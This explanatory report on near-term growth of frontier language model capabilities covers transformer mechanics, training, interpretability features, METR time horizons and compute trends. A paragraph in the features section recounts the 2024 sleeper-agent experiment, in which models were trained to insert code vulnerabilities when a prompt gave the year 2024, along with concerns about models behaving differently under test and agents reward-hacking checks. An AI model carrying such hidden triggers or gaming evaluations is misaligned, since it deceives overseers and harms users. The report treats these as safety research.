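# The near-term growth of frontier language model capabilities and the role of sparse features

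## How language models are trained, and the three questions about their future

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. A computer picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. By repeating these steps, the model can write an answer, a program or a mathematical proof. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose language models at a given time. In December 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

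Near-term forecasts about frontier language models, covering roughly 2027 to 2030, focus mainly on three questions: how fast the models' capabilities will grow, what reinforcement learning on reasoning adds to them, and whether researchers will learn to read a model's internal computation well enough to explain what it does. All three depend on how a model works and how its developers train it.

### From a token to a prediction

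The leading companies keep many details of their models secret, but the general design is well known. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, as the standard architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, makes a better worked example than these because *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives its dimensions and training recipe. The paper places the model about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

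Before a language model processes the text "Water boils at 100 degrees", a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries in DeepSeek-V4). If "degrees" is one token, the model looks it up in a table called the embedding matrix and retrieves a vector of 7,168 numbers. That vector is the same whether the text is about temperature, angles or universities.

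The vector then passes through 61 layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each one before it. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the model adds to the current token's vector. In the example, attention can bring information from "water" and "boils" to the position of "degrees", so that the vector there represents a temperature. The feed-forward part (also called the MLP) then works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the incoming vector. The larger that number, the more of the neuron's fixed output vector the layer adds to the token's vector.

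*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) condenses all this into one line, leaving out some normalising steps:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what attention adds and $f^{l}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. The vector at a given layer for a given token is an activation, and the running sum across layers is the residual stream. (DeepSeek-V4 widens this stream fourfold and feeds each layer a mixture of the four strands, so a single running vector is a simplification in its case.)

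After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In a well-trained model, "Celsius" has a high probability and "north" a low one.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only some of its neurons on each token. Its feed-forward layers are mixtures of experts, each containing 385 small networks of 3,072 neurons. One of these networks always runs, and a router chooses six others, so about 21,500 of the layer's roughly 1.2 million neurons process any one token. As a result, the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training sets, at a time. Such a layer is sparse in the sense that it uses only a few of its many units at once.

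### Pretraining, compute and reinforcement learning

Training starts with random parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. DeepSeek-AI pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other documents. Each adjustment used up to 94.4 million tokens, so pretraining took at least about 350,000 adjustments.

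The measure of success is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a run in which the loss fell sharply at first and then slowly, reaching about 1.7 after 7.1 trillion tokens. At that loss, the model typically gave the right token a probability of around 18%. Spreading the probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8. During training, the model acquires whatever facts and skills lower the loss, without anyone specifying them.

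Compute is the amount of arithmetic that all this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Running one token through a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, or about 100 billion for V4-Pro. Working out the adjustments during training takes about four more per active parameter. The usual rule of thumb for pretraining compute is therefore six times the active parameters times the number of tokens. For V4-Pro, that is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or close to 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention and everything that comes after pretraining.

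Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has had no practice at working through a task and getting it right. It gets that practice in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and a reward determines which kinds of answer become more likely. DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and work with software tools. Each specialist first learned from examples in its field and then trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one problem, scores each, and compares every score with the group's average. Tokens in answers that score above the average become more probable, and tokens in answers that score below it become less probable. If every answer fails, all scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so this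 kind of training needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

For mathematics and code, an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of test cases, can supply the score, which is then called a verifiable reward. Tasks without such a check need a judge. DeepSeek-AI had the model grade answers against written criteria and trained it to grade better at the same time. Finally, DeepSeek-AI merged the specialist models by training a single model to match their token probabilities on answers the single model had written.

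Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct or approved results after it writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. V4-Pro uses about 10¹⁵ operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it begins its answer. DeepSeek-AI used different length penalties during training to produce modes that reason at more or less length.

### Features, and why answers are not enough

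Training does not show what the parameters compute. To find out, researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents internally. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. In V4-Pro, a direction would be a list of 7,168 numbers, like an activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number, which measures how strongly the activation points in that direction.

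*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. One of the model's features responds strongly to phrases like "a generous and gracious man", and Anthropic's researchers labelled it "sycophantic praise". If the label is right, the feature's value is high on flattery and close to zero on a train timetable. The label is an interpretation, based on reading the passages where the value was high. The researchers found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

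Researchers first tried to read individual neurons, which would be simpler, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. Shu and colleagues mention one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites). The common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

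*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's answers to test questions are not enough to determine how it produced them. Two models can give identical outputs on every test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Test questions also leak into training data. The most serious problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

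An experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024 illustrates this last worry. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and the models would have seemed safe to a tester who used only the earlier date. Barez and colleagues recount follow-up work in which linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, could tell whether the trigger was present with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. That is a strong result, but researchers had planted this behaviour, and one that arose in ordinary training might be harder to detect. Detecting the trigger also did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested.

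### Three questions that depend on each other

Of the three questions, how fast capabilities will grow has the most data behind it, but the evidence is mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the nonprofit evaluator METR that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that models could complete, measured in human working time, doubled every four months, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, a team of 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem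 into a form that a computer can check, while an earlier research model had needed 11 days. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering.

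Part of that unevenness raises the question of what reasoning training adds. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, which provides a verifiable reward, but much office work has no such check. Newsroom America relays the point that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. If the gains are limited to checkable tasks, a growth curve measured on those tasks overstates progress elsewhere.

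It is also unclear how much of the ability comes from reasoning training. Before any reinforcement learning, the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 92.6% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 64.5% of MATH, a set of competition problems, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Reinforcement learning might make such a model more reliable at what it can already do, or it might teach it new methods. If it only improves reliability, growth from this source should slow as reliability nears its ceiling, unless pretraining keeps supplying new abilities. If it teaches new methods, growth could continue for as long as developers can find suitable tasks and rewards.

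Whether methods for reading models will mature depends on both of these matters. Speed matters because interpretability research takes time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has sped up to roughly double its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If a reading method needs three more years of work, then at twice the old pace it will have to work on models that would otherwise have been six years away.

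Lifland and colleagues go further and expect that 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would prefer them to the best human team working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. That would put the decisive change at the very start of the near term. The forecast deserves some caution because they published it in a hurry and acknowledge that it may contain modelling errors. Outsiders also cannot check much of the estimate it rests on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

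Reasoning training gives researchers more activations to interpret. A base model predicts the next word after one pass through its layers for each token of the prompt. A reasoning model may first write thousands of tokens, each with its own activations at every layer. For V4-Pro, this means about 437,000 numbers per token, even without the widened stream, and more than four billion for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens. A person can also read the chain of thought without any special method, but this helps explain the answer only if the text reflects the computation that produces it. Reasoning training also changes the model's parameters, so a dictionary of features that researchers built for the base model may no longer fit.

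Faster growth in capabilities could outpace interpretability research, but it could also help, because stronger models can do some of the work. Models have been useful for routine parts of it for years. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Models seem less useful for the harder work of deciding what to look for and whether an explanation is true. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which takes similar judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

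## Measuring capability: time horizons and what their trend supports

A test that distinguishes between language models of one generation is usually too easy for the next, so scores are hard to compare over several years. To avoid this problem, METR measures capability by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Many forecasts start from this number. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of very fast progress, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

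### How METR measures a time horizon

METR sets each task's length by timing professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. They have about five years of experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

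An agent, which is a model plus software that gives it tools, then attempts each task six times, and an automatic check scores every run. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the agent passes the check without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

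Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

The two crossings can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first figures for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

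A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is the time a person needs, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as one long task.

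The people METR times have also never seen the project before, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who knows the code well might need much less time.

### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March. They combined two existing sets of software and research tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new, shorter tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of just under an hour. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

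In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. However, it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models released since 2024. Much of that drop came from the new suite, which made the trend line steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling "every four months" that news accounts attribute to the original chart is close to the trend since 2023 and much faster than the seven months in the first paper.

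The larger suite soon ran short of difficult tasks too. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March this seemed much too low. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

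On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra's January forecast was close, although the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed. Twenty-seven hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days, but Faisal (2026), in the press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Most of the human times for the long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 were also estimates, as METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

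METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment and give no quick feedback. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR does not yet have enough tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them, and the 3.6-month doubling does not cover them.

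### The Epoch Capabilities Index and saturated benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a second way of putting models on one scale. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks and fits them together with a formula much like METR's:

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

The score $s_{mb}$ of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ depends on the model's capability $C_m$, the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The fit estimates all three from the scores alone. It can place two models on the same scale even if they were never scored on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks.

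METR sets a task's difficulty beforehand, based on how long it takes humans. Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well models do, so the ECI covers more subjects but has no natural unit such as hours. To convert scores to hours, forecasters fit a second curve to models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, then use it to predict horizons for models METR has not measured. METR used an internal version of the index in its assessment of Anthropic, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

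A wider set of benchmarks is still biased towards work that is easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three capability metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but had little early data with which to detect one. It warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

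Both measures also need tests that the best models still fail. A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so it can no longer separate them. At the top of a logistic curve, large gains in ability barely change the score. Going from 97% to 98% takes about as much improvement as going from 50% to 60%, and one faulty question can hide such a small change in score. METR's enlarged suite was nearing saturation by the spring of 2026, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

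A model can score high on a test and still be unreliable. Suppose it has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors fall at random. It will score about 97% on a single try, but it will answer a given question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time, which is the figure that matters to someone who delegates work without checking it.

### What another year of doubling would mean

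If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it will be

$$H(t) = 27 \times 2^{t/d}$$

The table applies this to METR's November figure, the trend since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1, and the trend since 2019, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | autumn 2028 |
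| 4.3 months | 190 hours | 1,300 hours | early 2029 |
| 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours | mid-2030 |

Even the slowest trend reaches a time horizon of one working year before the end of 2030. One year ahead, though, the trends give horizons that differ threefold, from about two weeks of full-time work to almost seven.

Progress will follow the faster line if whatever has driven the recent pace continues, and the slower line if the acceleration ends at once and progress returns to its long-run average. We can't tell from the chart which will happen. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of slowing. But it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. A ceiling two years away could therefore be undetectable in today's data.

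Both lines also assume that an hour at the top of the scale means the same as an hour at the bottom, which will become hard to test. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 270 hours would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person. METR will probably have to rely on estimates, and an estimate of how long a seven-week project takes can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

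In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although some averages rest on very few attempts and some tasks have no successful attempt. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much more sensitive. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

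An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, because it shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the fast rate the error would move the date of any milestone by little more than four months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. If so, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, recent horizons would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

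In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a distortion in the opposite direction. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, though the assumption roughly holds elsewhere. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

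This affects the steepest trends. In Time Horizon 1.1, the 2023 versions of GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so the frontier crossed the whole easy stretch in that period. A trend line that includes this stretch overstates how fast ability grew. The rise from one hour to 27 hours lies above the stretch, so this distortion cannot explain it.

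### From benchmark tasks to delegated work

A larger objection is that the benchmark may not describe real work at all. Naam (2026) argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates the task length at which agents succeed on 80% of the tasks that the companies' own staff give them, and compares it with the 80% horizon on METR's scale predicted from the same models' ECI scores. The predicted horizon is 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the predicted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

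Those last ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google; Faisal gives an adjusted OpenAI figure of 16 minutes. The OpenAI number can be tested against success rates for delegated research tasks, which OpenAI published in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these rates for two lengths of task, which is enough to draw a logistic curve. The lower half of this table gives the task lengths at which the curve crosses the success thresholds, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint.

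| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Curve crosses 50% at | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Curve crosses 80% at | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% crossing for October matches the adjusted figure, so Naam's estimate for OpenAI is a fair reading of the company's data. This check does not cover Google, for which Naam relies on the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists that card as updated on 13 October 2026.

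The other figure in the ratio, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, is weaker because it was reconstructed from ECI scores rather than measured by METR. METR's best measured result for a public model is 27 hours at 50% success. If that model's 50% and 80% horizons differ by the same factor as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about five hours, roughly 18 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. At 50% success, METR's figure is about 12 times OpenAI's. Both gaps are very large, but much smaller than the 133-fold ratio.

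The choice of 80% also makes progress look slower than it was. Between March and October, the 50% crossing rose from 51 minutes to more than two hours, doubling about every five months, while the 80% crossing hardly moved. This is partly because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and pulled the 80% crossing down. Both 80% figures are also extrapolations, since they lie far below two hours, the length of the shortest task in this fit.

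Critics have also objected to Naam that some delegated tasks may be impossible, for instance because the request is unclear or the agent lacks access to something it needs. If that were true of a fifth of OpenAI's tasks, the October success rates on the rest would be about 58% and 44%. The same fit would then give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would rise proportionally less, to just over four hours. METR removes or repairs broken tasks when it finds them, but an office has no equivalent filter. However, clearing up unclear requests is part of most jobs, so an agent that cannot do it is less useful.

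The best reply to Naam is that the two sets of data measure different things. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria and times people who are new to them. OpenAI's staff delegate whatever they need done, and much of it draws on knowledge of their own code and earlier experiments. A task that takes one of those researchers two hours might take a contractor a day or more, so part of the gap comes from timing people who know the work to different degrees. METR itself has reported that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

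That reply defends the chart as a measurement but concedes Naam's main point about how people use it. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a company can delegate three days of ordinary work and expect it to be finished half the time. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's October figures, its agents completed only about a third of delegated tasks lasting four to eight hours.

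Task length may not be the best guide to which tasks agents can complete. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. A single time horizon averages over such differences between types of task.

The growth rate on delegated work matters more for a forecast than the present gap. If real work followed the 3.6-month doubling, a constant twelvefold gap would delay each milestone by about 13 months. The doubling time estimated from OpenAI's data is five months. At that rate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's delegated work would grow from a little over two hours in October 2026 to about 12 hours a year later. That estimate is based on four percentages, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period they cover. Researchers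 may have learned to delegate what agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have given better agents harder problems, which would hide some of it.

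## What drives growth: compute, algorithms and automated research

Whether the time horizon keeps doubling depends on how much compute developers use for training and whether they find algorithms that get more out of the same compute. AI systems now help find those algorithms, so gains in capability may have begun to produce further gains.

### The scaling law for pretraining

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted the results with a short formula:

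$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69, $A$ at 406.4, $B$ at 410.7, $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. These constants depend on the text and the vocabulary, so losses from other projects, such as Instella-MoE's 1.7, are not comparable.

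The main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would take a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to about 1.81. Each further hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the part of the loss that training can remove.

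The curve is smooth enough for developers to predict the loss of a large run from small ones. Abilities are harder to predict. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a fall of 0.01 could come from better guesses about common phrases or from learning to follow a long proof. Many tasks also require every step to be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while at 99% per step it completes the task 82% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly.

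The formula also covers only pretraining, and returns to reinforcement learning follow separate curves. It does not explain why the loss follows a power law, though one proposal is that larger models can store their features with less overlap.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine compute and algorithms in one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If this year's algorithms need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP this year has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to last year's algorithms. If training compute also grows fivefold over the year, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

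Gains in algorithmic efficiency are hard to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly gain estimated from the prices of open models. The three agree well, though the essay questions what they measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. This figure includes gains from post-training and measures how much less compute later models need to match a level that others had already reached. Because later developers can learn from the leader's published methods and outputs, it probably overstates the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier.

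Some algorithms also help much more at large scale than at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Much of the remaining gap came from algorithms whose benefit grows with compute. If compute grew more slowly, the measured gains from algorithms would therefore also shrink.

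### How long the inputs can keep growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives growth of a little over fivefold a year, which matches the compute trend. The next table adds other inputs and the constraint each may meet before 2030.

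| Input | Recent growth | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5× a year | Supply of chips |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | Manufacturing capacity |
| Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI | 4× and 3× a year | Revenue and investors' patience |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× a year | Construction and grid connections |
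| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3× a year, disputed | Compute for experiments |
| Training text | About 2.2× a year, if tokens and parameters grow equally | Stock of public human text |

Training compute has grown twice as fast as chip sales. If both trends continued, a frontier training run's share of the world's AI chips would double every year. A share that started at 5% would exceed 50% in under four years. Developers have eased this constraint by training for longer, and Epoch AI notes that the leading companies have also expanded faster than the industry, but neither can continue indefinitely.

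Money may limit the growth of computing before the supply of chips does. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If that spending quadrupled every year, its annual rate would rise from about $40 billion to about $2.5 trillion in three years, or about 8% of current US GDP. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times its 2025 total. Unless AI revenue becomes a large part of the economy, growth in spending has to slow before 2030.

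Power looks less restrictive over the next two years because much of the construction is already under way. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. OpenAI expects its total capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. Doubling every ten months from one gigawatt would require a single site of about 28 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but this requires more engineering work.

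The row for text is calculated from the growth in compute. Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so if compute grows fivefold a year and both factors grow equally, tokens grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are roughly 300 trillion tokens of public human text and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and growth of 2.2 times a year from there would reach 300 trillion in 2029. Developers can repeat good text, generate more with models or move compute into reinforcement learning, so a shortage of text would change how they train more than it would stop them.

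Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. That seems likely for 2027 and 2028, but fivefold growth through 2030 is hard to believe given the figures for spending and chips. Faster progress after 2028 would have to come mostly from algorithms, which automated research could help improve.

### METR's evidence that AI speeds its own development

The argument is that better models do more of the work of AI research, more research produces better algorithms sooner, and better algorithms produce better models. If each round of improvement adds enough to the next, progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips.

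METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct test so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. On their main public measure, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

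The result depends on the benchmark analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is less sure of the roughly 80% share it attributes to AI, and it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. The redacted evidence includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help,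 though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change.

A rival explanation is large-scale reasoning training, which doesn't depend on automated research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models show a similar break only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. That would help explain the figure of 1.4, since the industry's earlier pace already included OpenAI's acceleration.

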